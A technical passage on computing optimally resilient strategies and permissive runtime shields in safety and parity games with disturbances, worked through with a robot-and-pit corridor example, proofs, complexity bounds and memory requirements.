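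Every round except the last adds at least one vertex, so the largest finite value is smaller than the number of vertices. The program needs to process each edge only once if it keeps a count, for each controller vertex, of the ordinary edges that do not yet lead into the set.

### A corridor with a pit

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a pit at cell 0 and open cells 1 to 5. At each step, the robot can stay still or move one cell in either direction. A gust overrides the move and pushes the robot one cell towards the pit. The rule is never to enter the pit.

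Only the pit gets the value 0, because a robot on cell 1 can stay there. Cell 1 has a disturbance edge into the pit, so it gets 1. Cell 2 has a disturbance edge to cell 1, so it gets 2, and the pattern continues up to cell 5. Cell i therefore has resilience i, which means the robot can survive any i − 1 gusts, but i gusts in a row push it into the pit. The largest finite value possible in a graph with six vertices is 5.

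The values depend on whether the robot can stay in its cell. If cell 4 were a slope on which the robot could only roll down to cell 3, the value of cell 4 would be 3 instead of 4. The value of cell 5 would drop to 4, because a gust there would push the robot onto the slope.

Stronger gusts also lower the values. If a gust pushes the robot two cells, or from cell 1 into the pit, cells 1 and 2 both have value 1. A gust in cell 3 or 4 pushes the robot into cell 1 or 2, so cells 3 and 4 have value 2, and cell 5 has value 3.

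| Corridor | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts of one cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | None |
| Gusts of two cells | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Gusts of one cell, with a shelter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ω+1 |

The last row adds a sheltered cell 6, which has no disturbance edges. A robot there can stay forever, so cell 6 gets ω+1. A robot on cell 5 needs only one undisturbed step to be permanently safe, but the cell keeps its value of 5 because five gusts in a row would leave the robot no chance to take that step.

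### Why ω never occurs

Safety rules on finite graphs rule out resilience ω because every violation happens at some definite step.

If a strategy survives every finite number of disturbances from a given vertex, it also survives infinitely many. Suppose it failed in a play with infinitely many disturbances. That play would reach an unsafe vertex after finitely many steps, say 1,000. A play with the same first 1,000 steps and no disturbances afterwards would also break the rule, but with at most 1,000 disturbances, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy survives every finite number.

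This argument concerns a single strategy, but the resilience of a vertex is a supremum over all strategies. A vertex could still have resilience ω if every finite number of disturbances had a strategy that tolerated it, but no one strategy worked for all of them. Neider and colleagues construct such a case using a vertex with infinitely many outgoing edges. Suppose the corridor is infinitely long and the robot first chooses its starting cell. It can always choose a cell that lets it tolerate more gusts, so its tolerance has no finite upper limit, but a long enough run of gusts defeats it from any cell.

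This can't happen on a finite graph because the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. From a vertex that never received a finite value, the controller player always has a move to another such vertex, and neither the environment player nor a disturbance can take the play to a vertex with a finite value. Rules about recurring goals are different because a play can break them even though no single step is a violation.

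### Three permissive shields

An optimally resilient strategy prescribes one move at each vertex, which leaves nothing for a learned policy to decide. For safety rules, though, the table of resilience values is enough to build a permissive shield. When the policy at a controller vertex v proposes a move to v′, the shield looks up both values and applies one of these rules:

- The winning-region shield allows the move if r(v′) ≥ 1.
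- The no-loss shield allows the move if r(v′) ≥ r(v).
- The reserve shield allows the move if r(v′) ≥ min(K, r(v)), where K is a reserve that the designer chooses.

The winning-region shield is the ordinary permissive shield. The no-loss and reserve shields, and the results about them below, are this report's own analysis, based on the published algorithm.

Inside the winning region, the reserve shield with K = 1 is the same as the winning-region shield, and with K = ω+1 it is the same as the no-loss shield. One proof therefore establishes for all three shields that the system stays safe in every play that starts at v₀ and has fewer than min(K, r(v₀)) disturbances, whichever allowed moves the policy chooses.

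Let g(v) = min(K, r(v)), the part of the resilience that the shield protects. An allowed move leads to a vertex v′ with r(v′) ≥ g(v). Since g(v) is at most K, g(v′) ≥ g(v). The environment player's moves can't lower r, so they can't lower g. A disturbance lowers r, and therefore g, by at most one. After d disturbances, g is therefore at least g(v₀) − d. As long as d is smaller than g(v₀), g is at least 1 at the current vertex, so that vertex is safe. If K and r(v₀) are both ω+1, disturbances do not lower g, and the system survives infinitely many of them.

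The shield also always leaves at least one move available, because each controller vertex has an ordinary edge to a vertex of equal or higher value. Neider and colleagues use the same induction to prove that one positional strategy is optimal. Here, the policy can instead choose freely among several moves, and can choose differently each time it returns to a vertex.

The no-loss shield guarantees the full resilience of the starting vertex. The reserve shield guarantees safety under up to K − 1 disturbances if the starting vertex has a value of at least K. The winning-region shield guarantees safety only if no disturbance occurs.

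No shield without memory can allow more moves and give the same guarantee from every starting vertex. Suppose such a shield allowed a move from v to some v′ with r(v′) < min(K, r(v)). If the policy made that move, r(v′) disturbances would then be enough to defeat the shield, but the guarantee from v requires it to survive that many. A shield with memory could count past disturbances and relax its rule after each one.

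Grover and colleagues give the example of a drone whose shortest route passes so close to trees that wind could blow it into them. A more resilient route keeps a buffer from the trees. Any position from which one gust can cause a collision has a value of at most 1, so a reserve shield with K = 2 enforces this buffer and leaves the rest of the route to the policy. On the platform, K = 2 lets the robot go from square 3 into the gate, but K = 3 does not.

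A vertex can have the value 0 without being unsafe itself, like the position of a car that is too close to a cliff to brake in time. The shields guarantee nothing there, but the choice of move can still matter because, as Neider and colleagues point out, a lucky disturbance may return the play to the winning region from one losing vertex but not from another. The 2016 method of Dallal and colleagues also covers this kind of recovery for safety rules.

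### Disturbances that depend on the action

These shields check only where a move is supposed to lead. This is enough if the disturbance edges depend only on the current vertex, because r(v) already accounts for all of them. In the model of Samuel and colleagues, each action has its own disturbances, so the check is insufficient because r(v) is the value for the best action and the policy may propose a different one.

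Suppose the robot in the corridor can stay on its cell in two ways. If it braces, a gust pushes it one cell, as before. If it stands loosely, a gust pushes it three cells. The resilience values do not change, because the robot can always brace. On cell 3, both actions keep the robot in place when there is no gust, so all three shields allow both. But if the robot stands loosely there, a single gust pushes it into the pit, although the no-loss shield is supposed to guarantee that it survives two gusts from cell 3.

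The shield therefore needs a second check. In state q, it allows action u only if

- every state q′ in δ_nor(q, u) has r(q′) ≥ g(q), and
- every state q′ in δ_dist(q, u) has r(q′) ≥ g(q) − 1.

The earlier proof then applies again, because the second condition ensures that a disturbance lowers g by at most one, whichever allowed action the policy takes. The action that gives q its resilience always meets both conditions, so at least one action is always allowed. With K = 3, the robot may stand loosely on cell 5, because a gust would leave it on cell 2. It may not stand loosely on cells 3 or 4. The no-loss shield requires it to brace on every cell except cell 1, where a gust is fatal whether or not it braces.

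The values also need a different computation. A state gets a value of at most k if each of its actions has a normal result with value at most k or a disturbed result with value at most k − 1. To compute this, Samuel and colleagues work in rounds, each time deleting the actions that could lead, with or without a disturbance, to a state that already had a value when the round began.

### What the reserve costs the policy

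Resilience can conflict with the task the policy is trained to do. Suppose the policy starts on cell 5 of the corridor without a shelter, earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on cell 1, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose also that no gust comes. Under the winning-region shield, the policy walks to cell 1 in four steps and stays there, for a total discounted reward of 0.99⁴/0.01, or about 96. Under the no-loss shield, or the reserve shield with K of 2 or more, it earns nothing because it may not step onto cell 1.

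The conflict is less severe if the reward falls gradually with distance. The last column of the table shows the results for a reward of 1/i per step in cell i.

| Shield | Closest cell to the pit that the policy can choose | Gusts that it can survive there | Reward per step there, if only cell 1 pays | Reward per step there, if cell i pays 1/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning-region | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
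| Reserve, K = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Reserve, K = 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| No-loss | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1/5 |

Another drawback of the no-loss shield is that the policy can never undo a move that raised its resilience. A robot that walks from cell 2 to cell 4 may not go back. If the corridor has the sheltered cell 6, a robot that enters it must stay there forever, since every other cell has a lower value. A reserve shield with K = 3 lets the robot leave the shelter and use cells 3 to 5. This makes the reserve shield more practical for most tasks, and the designer can change K without recomputing the table. The right K depends partly on how often gusts come, which the resilience values do not include.

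None of the three shields makes the robot recover after a gust. If a gust pushes it from cell 2 to cell 1 under the reserve shield with K = 2, the shield lets the robot stay there, because min(2, 1) = 1. The policy then collects the reward that the shield had blocked, and the next gust can be fatal. If gusts occur during training, the policy may learn to wait on cell 2 for a gust. A robot that starts on cell 1 can stay there under all three shields.

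A designer can close this loophole by requiring the robot to move towards a cell with value K whenever it is below K and such a cell is within reach. With K = 3, the robot then needs at most two undisturbed steps to restore its reserve, which gives the repeated recovery that Huang and colleagues require for k-resilience. *Quantitative Reductions and Vertex-Ranked Infinite Games* (Weinert, 2018) describes a related way to compute strategies that become more resilient after a start-up phase. Vertices that tolerate fewer disturbances get higher ranks, and the strategy minimises the highest rank that recurs forever instead of the highest rank that ever occurs. In the corridor with a shelter, such a strategy walks from cell 1 to cell 6. With forced recovery to K = 2, the shield only sends the robot back to cell 2. A gust can still put the robot on cell 1, but the policy then earns the reward for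 only one step.

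## Computing tolerance for goals that must recur

In the corridor with a pit at cell 0, a robot that only has to stay out of the pit can protect itself from gusts by keeping its distance. Suppose it must also keep returning to a charging station on cell 1, beside the pit, where one gust is fatal. This requirement lowers the resilience of cell 5 from 5 to 1, and every other open cell also has resilience 1.

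To write this rule as a parity objective, the designer gives the station colour 2 and every other cell colour 1. The pit is still a sink, so a play that ends there has 1 as its highest recurring colour and loses.

### Why the safety method fails

The algorithm for safety rules adds a vertex to its set when the environment player can force the play from that vertex into the set. With the station on cell 1, the algorithm would still give cell 5 the value 5, because nothing can force the robot to leave cell 5 for cell 1. The robot has to go to cell 1 only because it would otherwise break the rule, and the attractor computation does not account for this.

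Under a safety rule, a robot that always moves to a vertex of equal or higher resilience does as well as any strategy can. When a goal must recur, the same robot can lose even if no gust occurs, so a correct table of resilience values is not enough to choose its moves. Suppose the station is on cell 3. Cells 3, 4 and 5 then all have resilience 3, as the calculation below shows. The no-loss shield would let the robot wait on cell 5 forever, because it never moves to a cell of lower resilience, but the robot would never reach the station.

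Neider and colleagues trace the difference to maximally permissive strategies, on which Dallal and colleagues' method for safety games depends. A safety game has one largest set of moves from which the controller player can choose freely and still win, but games with recurring goals have no such set. For example, a strategy that lets the robot wait on cell 5 for up to ten steps before it heads for the station wins, as does one that allows eleven steps, or a thousand. A strategy that allowed all these waits would let the robot wait forever. A runtime shield therefore needs some other way to make a learned policy pursue its goal.

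### The two updates

Neider and colleagues' algorithm uses a ranking r, a table that assigns whole numbers to some vertices and leaves the others blank. It first solves the game without disturbances. The initial ranking r₀ assigns 0 to every vertex in the environment player's winning region and leaves the rest blank.

It then alternates between two updates. The disturbance update looks for vertices from which a single disturbance leads to a vertex that already has a value:

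r′(v) = min({r(v)} ∪ {r(v′) + 1 : v′ has a value and (v, v′) ∈ D}).

If v is blank, the term r(v) drops out, and if no disturbance edge leads from v to a vertex with a value, v stays blank. The safety algorithm contains the same step.

The risk update replaces the attractor. For each value k in the table, the program solves a game in which the controller player has to satisfy the original rule and also avoid every vertex with a value of k or less. The environment player wins from the vertices in

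Aₖ = W₁(𝒜, Win ∩ Safety({v : r(v) ≤ k})),

and the update sets

r′(v) = min{k : v ∈ Aₖ}.

Here 𝒜 is the arena, Win is the set of plays that satisfy the rule, Safety(U) is the set of plays that never visit U, and W₁ is the environment player's winning region. A vertex that is not in any Aₖ stays blank.

A vertex can be in Aₖ because the environment player can force a visit to a vertex with a low value, or because the controller player can avoid such vertices only by breaking the rule. The safety algorithm does not check for the second case. If the rule is itself a safety rule, the second case never arises, so Aₖ is just an attractor and the two algorithms compute the same values.

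The disturbance update of r₀ gives r₁, the risk update of r₁ gives r₂, and so on, until neither update changes the ranking. The final ranking, r\*, gives the resilience of every vertex that has a value. The blank vertices have resilience ω or ω+1.

### The corridor with a station

With the station on cell 1, the first two updates determine all the values. The disturbance update gives cell 1 the value 1, since a gust there pushes the robot into the pit. The program then computes the set of cells from which the robot can keep visiting the station while avoiding cells 0 and 1. This set is empty because the station is on cell 1, so the risk update gives cells 2 to 5 the value 1.

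With the station on cell 3, the risk updates add nothing until the program reaches the station:

| Step | Update | New values | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial ranking | Pit: 0 | The robot cannot climb out |
| 1 | Disturbance | Cell 1: 1 | A gust pushes the robot into the pit |
| 2 | Risk | None | From cells 2 to 5, the robot can use the station and avoid cell 1 |
| 3 | Disturbance | Cell 2: 2 | A gust pushes the robot to cell 1 |
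| 4 | Risk | None | From cells 3 to 5, the robot can use the station and avoid cells 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Disturbance | Cell 3: 3 | A gust pushes the robot to cell 2 |
| 6 | Risk | Cells 4 and 5: 3 | The robot has to enter cell 3 to use the station |

Cells 1 and 2 keep the values they had under the safety rule, because a robot there is already closer to the pit than the station is. In general, if the station is on cell s, cell i has resilience min(i, s). Moving the station away from the pit can therefore raise the tolerance of the whole corridor, which no change to the controller can do.

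| Rule | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only avoid the pit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Keep visiting a station on cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep visiting a station on cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep visiting a station on cell 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A shelter helps only if the robot can do its work there. Under the safety rule, the sheltered cell 6 has resilience ω+1. If the station is on cell 3, the resilience of cell 6 is only 3, because the robot has to leave the shelter. If the station is inside the shelter, the robot can go in and stay, so cell 6 keeps resilience ω+1.

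Resilience is calculated for the worst possible timing of disturbances, so it does not depend on how often the robot visits the station. With the station on cell 1, a robot that charges once a day has the same resilience as one that never leaves the station.

The robot may also have a choice of goals. Suppose it can satisfy the rule by repeatedly visiting either a fast charger on cell 1 or a slow one on cell 3. Cells 3 to 5 then have resilience 3, but the robot must use the slow charger to achieve this. Neider and colleagues describe the same conflict in a small parity game where a higher recurring colour means better performance. One move leads to a vertex with colour 2 and resilience 1, the other to a vertex with colour 0 and resilience 2. They leave open how to compute strategies that balance performance and resilience.

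### Why each value is final

Neither update ever lowers a value that a vertex already has, although both are allowed to. Steps 1 and 2 assign only the value 1, steps 3 and 4 only the value 2, and so on. Neider and colleagues prove this by induction on the step number. A new value can't be too high, because a disturbance update raises the largest value in the table by at most one and a risk update doesn't raise it at all. It is harder to show that later steps can't assign a value that is too low.

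If step 5, a disturbance update, gave a vertex v the value 2, there would be a disturbance edge from v to a vertex v′ with value 1. But v′ must have received that value in step 1 or 2, so the disturbance update in step 3 would already have given v the value 2.

For risk updates, suppose that step 6 gave v the value 2. From v, the environment player could either make the controller break the rule or force a visit to a vertex with a value of at most 2. Every such vertex had its value by step 4. If it received the value in step 4, which is a risk update, the environment player can continue from there and either make the controller break the rule or reach a vertex that had a value of at most 2 after step 3. By playing these two strategies in sequence, the environment player could do the same from v, so step 4 would already have given v the value 2.

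This makes the algorithm much simpler to implement. In round k, the program first gives the value k to every vertex without a value that has a disturbance edge to a vertex of value k − 1. It then solves one game in which the controller player has to satisfy the rule while avoiding every vertex that already has a value. It also gives the value k to any remaining vertices from which the environment player wins this game. The program stops when the first step of a round finds no new vertices.

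As with safety rules, every round except the last gives a value to at least one vertex, so the largest finite value is smaller than the number of vertices.

### Separating ω+1 from ω

The blank vertices are the ones with a resilience of at least ω, meaning that no finite number of disturbances is enough to defeat the controller. Because neither update changes r\*, every disturbance edge from a blank vertex leads to another blank vertex, and the controller can satisfy the rule from any blank vertex without leaving the blank region. It can therefore start afresh after each disturbance, and if there are finitely many, it wins the undisturbed play that follows the last one.

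To find out which of them also tolerate infinitely many disturbances, Neider and colleagues construct a second game, the rigged game, in which the environment player decides when disturbances happen. Giving the environment player this choice is not too pessimistic here, because even a hostile opponent can't cause more than infinitely many disturbances.

The construction adds a copy v̄ of every controller vertex v. The original v belongs to the environment player, who can either follow one of the disturbance edges from v or pass the turn by moving to v̄. At v̄, the controller player picks one of the ordinary edges from v. The environment's own vertices keep their edges, and every edge in the new graph is treated as ordinary. A play in the rigged game satisfies the rule if it does so after the copies are deleted from the sequence. For a parity rule, the designer gives v̄ the same colour as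 v. The new graph has at most twice as many vertices as the original.

A vertex has resilience ω+1 exactly when the controller player wins the rigged game from that vertex. The proof translates every play of one game into a play of the other, and it holds for any rule.

For a simple example of ω, suppose builders fill in the corridor's pit, so that cell 0 is ordinary floor where gusts have no effect and the robot can move from there to cell 1. The station is on cell 5. Without gusts, the robot can reach the station from every cell, so the environment player's winning region is empty, r₀ is blank, and the updates leave it blank. In the rigged game, the environment player can send a gust at every step and keep the robot away from the station forever. Any finite number of gusts only delays the robot, so all six cells have resilience ω. If the station is on cell 0 instead, gusts push the robot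 towards it, and every cell has resilience ω+1.

Two strategies with resilience ω can still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. Neider and colleagues describe a game in which every vertex has resilience ω and the controller makes only one choice, between two routes. On the first route, it takes two consecutive disturbances to reach the only vertex with an odd colour. On the second, one disturbance is enough, but disturbances can happen in fewer places. If the odd colour stands for an unanswered request, the first route is better at preventing such failures and the second is better at avoiding disturbances, even though both have the same resilience.

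### A game with every kind of value

Neider and colleagues illustrate the whole algorithm with a parity game on ten vertices, v₁ to v₁₀. Without disturbances, the environment player wins only from v₁, which has colour 1 and which the play can never leave.

| Vertex | Colour | Resilience | What determines the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | The controller loses without any disturbance |
| v₂ | 2 | 1 | A disturbance leads to v₁ |
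| v₃ | 1 | 1 | The environment can move to v₂ |
| v₄ | 1 | 1 | The controller has to move to v₂ to see an even colour |
| v₅ | 0 | 2 | A disturbance leads to v₃ |
| v₆ | 1 | 1 | The environment can move to v₄ |
| v₇ | 0 | ω | Disturbances are harmful only if they recur forever |
| v₈ | 1 | ω | The play returns to v₇ |
| v₉ | 0 | ω+1 | No disturbance leads to an odd colour |
| v₁₀ | 0 | ω+1 | No disturbance leads to an odd colour |

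The initial ranking gives v₁ the value 0. The first disturbance update finds only v₂. Without disturbances, the controller can meet its goal from v₂ by staying there forever, because 2 is even. But at any step there, a disturbance can lead to v₁.

The first risk update determines where the controller player can win while avoiding v₁ and v₂. From v₃, the environment player can move straight to v₂. At v₄, the controller player can avoid v₂ by staying, but staying forever loses because v₄ has colour 1, so the controller player must eventually move to v₂. From v₆, the environment player can move to v₄, where the controller player has the same problem. All three vertices therefore get the value 1. An attractor would have found v₃ but not v₄ or v₆.

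The second disturbance update gives v₅ the value 2, because a disturbance there leads to v₃. Later updates assign no further values. From each of the remaining four vertices, the controller can win while avoiding v₁ to v₆, and no disturbance leads from these four vertices to any of those six.

The rigged game then separates these four. At v₇, the environment player can use a disturbance to move the play to v₈, which has colour 1, and can repeat this each time the play returns. The highest recurring colour is then 1, so the controller loses. From v₉ and v₁₀, the controller can keep the play on vertices of colour 0 however many disturbances occur.

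### Why the values are correct

The proof for finite values must show that no strategy can do better than r\* and that some strategy achieves it. Both parts use prefix-independence, which means that adding or removing a finite stretch at the start of a play doesn't change whether the play satisfies the rule. Parity objectives have this property because they depend only on the colours that recur forever.

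To prove that no strategy can do better, we fix any controller strategy and any vertex v with a finite value, then construct a losing play that starts at v, follows the strategy and has at most r\*(v) disturbances. The construction traces back how each vertex got its value. If a disturbance update assigned the value, the play follows the corresponding disturbance edge to a vertex whose value is one lower. If a risk update assigned it, the environment player has a strategy that either makes the controller break the rule at once or leads to a vertex whose value is no higher and was assigned at an earlier step. If the value is 0, the environment player can win from that vertex without any more disturbances.

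Each stage of this construction leads to a vertex that received its value in an earlier step, so there are finitely many stages. The play ends with an infinite stretch that breaks the rule, and because the rule is prefix-independent, the whole play breaks it too. Each disturbance uses up one unit of the value, so the play contains at most r\*(v) disturbances. In the ten-vertex game, for example, no strategy can prevent this sequence from v₅: a disturbance leads to v₃, the environment player moves to v₂, and a second disturbance leads to v₁.

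To show that some strategy achieves the values in r\*, the proof uses the fact that neither update changes the final table. A disturbance therefore lowers the value by at most one. From every vertex v with a positive value, the controller player also has a strategy that satisfies the rule and, without disturbances, never visits a vertex with a value below r\*(v). The controller follows this strategy until a disturbance moves the play to another vertex, then switches to that vertex's strategy.

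If there are fewer than r\*(v) disturbances, the last one leads to a vertex whose value is still at least 1. The controller's strategy wins the undisturbed rest of the play and therefore, by prefix-independence, the whole play. From v₅, a single disturbance can take the play to v₃ and the environment player can move it on to v₂, but the controller then stays on v₂ and wins. Switching between strategies this way uses memory, because the controller has to track which one it is following. A further construction removes the need for memory in parity games.

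### What the computation costs

If the largest finite value is n, the program has to solve n + 2 games: one for the initial ranking, one for each value from 1 to n, and the rigged game. The ten-vertex example requires four games. Since n is smaller than the number of vertices, the number of games grows at most linearly with the size of the graph. The program can also shrink each game before solving it by deleting the vertices from which the environment player can force a visit to a vertex with a value. It then solves the original kind of game on the remaining graph.

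For parity rules, every one of these games is a parity game. Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that solves a parity game with n vertices and m colours in time O(n^(log m + 6)). This is quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the number of colours. They also proved a bound of O(n⁵ + 2^(m log m + 6m)). With a fixed number of colours, such as the two needed for the station in the corridor, this second bound grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of vertices. Solving a linear number of games instead of one adds one to the exponent, so optimally resilient strategies for parity games can also be computed in quasipolynomial time.

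The algorithm uses the solver as a subroutine, so any faster solver also speeds up the resilience computation. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced an algorithm that solves parity games in O(n²(n + m)) time, where m is the number of edges. If its proof is correct, resilience in parity games can be computed in polynomial time. In October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, where the rule limits a long-run average such as energy use per step. These rules are prefix-independent, so the same method should compute their resilience values in quasipolynomial time.

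In practice, running time depends more on the number of different resilience values than on the number of vertices. This fits the unicycle experiments of Samuel and colleagues, where the run with more values took much longer. Neider and colleagues, however, report that the extra work had little effect on overall performance in preliminary experiments with a prototype built on the parity game solver Oink, though they give no figures. A designer who expects many levels of tolerance should plan for the larger overhead.

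Other ways to handle failures in parity games are more limited or require more computation. Neider and colleagues note that a reduction to energy parity games, in which the controller must also keep a resource from running out, finds the finite values with the same complexity. But it can't distinguish ω from ω+1, and nobody has established whether it works for other kinds of rules. They also compare their method with games studied by Brihaye and colleagues, in which a saboteur causes the failures. In those games, deciding whether the controller can satisfy a parity rule while keeping the cost of the sabotage below a threshold is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

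### When the algorithm applies

The method isn't restricted to parity rules, but the game has to meet three conditions.

The game must be determined, meaning that from every vertex one of the two players has a winning strategy. The versions of the game in which the controller player also has to avoid some set of vertices must be determined too. Without determinacy, neither player might have a winning strategy from some vertex. That vertex's resilience would be 0, because the controller can't guarantee a win even without disturbances, but the initial ranking would leave it blank because the environment can't guarantee a win either. All parity games are determined, as is every game whose rule is a Borel set, which includes practically every rule in the literature.

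A program must also be able to solve these versions of the game and the rigged game and compute winning strategies for them. This condition is necessary because finding an optimally resilient strategy includes finding a winning one.

The algorithm requires a prefix-independent rule, meaning that no finite initial part of a run affects whether the run satisfies the rule. Suppose a robot may bump into a wall at most three times over its whole life, and does so only when a gust pushes it. A robot that starts away from the wall survives any three gusts but not four, so its resilience is 4. The algorithm misses this limit because it ignores bumps that happened before the current vertex. It finds no vertex from which the robot loses without gusts, so the initial ranking is empty and the updates never begin. The rigged game then shows only that infinitely many gusts would be too many. The algorithm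 therefore reports ω, which wrongly implies that the robot can survive any finite number of gusts. Neider and colleagues use a general version of this example, with a limit of k visits to a vertex.

The algorithm can also give a value that is too low. In another example from the paper, the controller loses only if the play starts in a vertex v′ and stays there forever. The controller therefore wins every play that starts in the neighbouring vertex v, so v has resilience ω+1. But a disturbance edge leads from v to v′, which has the value 0, so the algorithm gives v the value 1. This error is safe, but it might lead a designer to reject a good controller.

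Safety rules are not prefix-independent either, so the designer has to turn the unsafe vertices into sinks before using this algorithm. For the wall example, the designer similarly has to add a counter to the graph, so that "on cell 2 after one bump" and "on cell 2 after three bumps" become different vertices. The counter then becomes part of the controller's memory.

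## How much memory the shield needs

The strategy described so far for recurring goals needs memory because it switches to a new plan after each disturbance. Neider and colleagues proved that every parity game on a finite arena has a single positional strategy that is optimally resilient from every vertex, so this memory is unnecessary in parity games.

Some other rules require memory even without disturbances. For these, *Optimality and Resilience in Parity Games* (Weinert, 2018) shows that an optimally resilient strategy needs no more memory states than the largest of the winning strategies the algorithm builds it from. Those include strategies for the smaller games in which the controller must also avoid vertices of low resilience. So if a risky route needs no memory but the safe route does, the bound allows for the safe route's memory.

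### Joining the plans

In the corridor with a pit at cell 0 and a charging station on cell 3, cell 1 has resilience 1, cell 2 has resilience 2, and cells 3 to 5 have resilience 3. For each cell, the algorithm has a positional plan that wins from that cell and, without gusts, never enters a cell of lower resilience. The plan for cell 1 only has to avoid the pit, so it might move the robot to the station and then back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. The plan for cell 3 also has to avoid cells 1 and 2, so it might keep the robot on cell 3. The two plans would then give different moves for a robot on cell 3.

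Neider and colleagues settle such conflicts with a fixed list of all the vertices. Let P(u, v) be the move that u's plan makes at vertex v, and let R(u) be the set of vertices that u's plan can reach without disturbances. The joined strategy is

σ(v) = P(m(v), v), where m(v) is the first u in the list with v ∈ R(u).

The list must begin with the most resilient vertices. Since v's own plan starts at v, m(v) is at least as resilient as v. m(v) can't be more resilient than v, because no plan leads to a vertex less resilient than the one it starts from. An undisturbed move therefore never lowers the resilience, and a disturbance lowers it by at most one.

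The strategy must also follow some plan for long enough to reach the goal. After an undisturbed move, the robot is at a vertex that the current plan can reach, so the strategy either keeps that plan or changes to one nearer the front of the list. The list is finite, so these changes eventually stop after the last disturbance. From then on, the play follows one winning plan, and the controller wins the whole play because a parity rule does not depend on any finite beginning.

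For vertices with resilience ω+1, R(u) also includes every vertex that the plan can reach after any number of disturbances, because disturbances may never stop. A disturbance then can't move the strategy back down the list, so the changes still stop.

The preprint by Neider and colleagues and Weinert's thesis both put the least resilient vertices first in the list, which appears to be a slip, so anyone implementing this from either one should check the order. In the corridor, the published order would make a robot on cell 3 use cell 1's plan and step down to cell 2. Two gusts would then push it into the pit, although a robot on cell 3 should survive any two. The proof works with the order reversed, so the theorem is unaffected.

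A designer can avoid the list if the solver returns, for each resilience level, one plan that wins from every vertex at that level or above. Such plans always exist in parity games. At each vertex, the strategy uses the plan for that vertex's level. After the last disturbance, the level can only stay the same or rise, and it can rise only finitely often, so the play again eventually follows a single plan. This follows from the same argument but appears in neither publication.

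The joined strategy needs no signal of a disturbance, since it looks up only the robot's current vertex. Past gusts don't matter either, because resilience measures how many further disturbances the controller can survive. A robot that reaches cell 3 after ten gusts can survive as many further gusts as one that starts there.

### What the shield still has to store

A positional strategy can still require memory, because the arena may already contain some. Suppose the robot must keep visiting both the station on cell 3 and a depot on cell 5. On cell 4, it has to go up if it last visited the station and down if it last visited the depot. A two-state automaton records which one it visited last, and the designer combines this automaton with the corridor, which doubles the number of vertices from 6 to 12. The optimal strategy is positional on the larger graph, but the robot still has to store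 one bit.

Neider and colleagues prove that adding such an automaton leaves the resilience of the starting vertex unchanged. Their automaton reads the vertex that the play actually reaches, including after a disturbance. An implementation that monitors only commands would record a visit to the depot when the robot on cell 4 tries to move there, even if a gust pushes it down to cell 3 instead.

The shield also has to store the results of the synthesis. A positional strategy is a table with one move for each vertex, and a permissive safety shield needs the resilience values as well. At one byte per vertex, the table for a graph with a million vertices takes a megabyte. The table does not change while the robot runs, and the RESCOT controllers showed that the extra resilience levels need not make it much larger.

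The theorem removes only the need to record past disturbances. It does not shrink the automaton for the rule or the table of results.

### Rules that depend on how a run begins

The joining argument uses the fact that a parity rule ignores any finite beginning. For other rules, such as the limit of three bumps into a wall, the designer first has to add a counter to the graph. Neider and colleagues give a general version with a limit of k visits to a vertex, where the counter needs k+1 memory states and no smaller automaton works. The resulting strategy uses this counter unnecessarily. The controller has only one possible move at each vertex, so its only strategy is positional and already optimal.

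A permissive shield may still have a use for the counter. Each bump reduces the number of gusts the robot can still survive, so a shield that has to keep a reserve must know how many bumps remain.

Under such rules, optimal resilience can take more memory than winning. Neider and colleagues describe a game where the controller can win by waiting at one vertex forever, but a disturbance there leads to a part of the graph where winning takes infinite memory. They find the example of limited interest because the controller would need infinite memory to win from that part anyway. They know of no *type* of rule for which winning never takes memory but optimal resilience does, and leave open whether one exists.

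### When more memory still helps

Two strategies with the same resilience can expose the robot to very different amounts of risk. With the station back on cell 1, next to the pit, every open cell has resilience 1. Under a positional strategy, the robot has to spend at least half its time on cell 1. It can stay there or move back and forth between cells 1 and 2, but it can't go past cell 2 and return, because it would have to make different moves on cell 2 on the way out and on the way back.

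With a ten-bit counter that counts up to 1,000, the robot can wait on cell 5 and spend only one step in 1,000 on the station. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a gust, the shuttling robot lasts about 2,000 steps on average and the waiting robot lasts about a million.

Neider and colleagues give a smaller game with the same property. For every optimally resilient strategy with finite memory, another with more memory makes the risky visit less often, so no finite-memory strategy is best. More memory only postpones the risky visits, because the rule requires the robot to return infinitely often.

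Deadlines can greatly increase the memory a shield needs. Weinert studies parity games in which odd colours stand for requests and larger even colours for answers, and measures each play by the longest wait that keeps recurring. In a game with n vertices, if the controller can bound the wait at all, a positional strategy, which uses no memory, can keep it to at most n steps. Shorter waits may take more memory. In one game with 11 odd colours, a positional strategy guarantees a wait of at most 153 steps, while the best possible guarantee, 143 steps, takes 1,024 memory states. In a separate family of games, the memory for the best strategy grows exponentially with the size of the graph, although a positional strategy is at most two steps slower.

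A deadline can also lower resilience. In one of Weinert's examples, the recurring wait is 1 without disturbances, 3 after one disturbance and 5 after two, and a third disturbance makes the controller lose. The controller can therefore survive two disturbances if the deadline is 5, one if it is 3 and none if it is 1. Weinert computes this trade-off by treating any wait longer than the deadline as a violation and finding the resilience for each deadline. This takes exponential time in general, or polynomial space if edge costs can't be negative.

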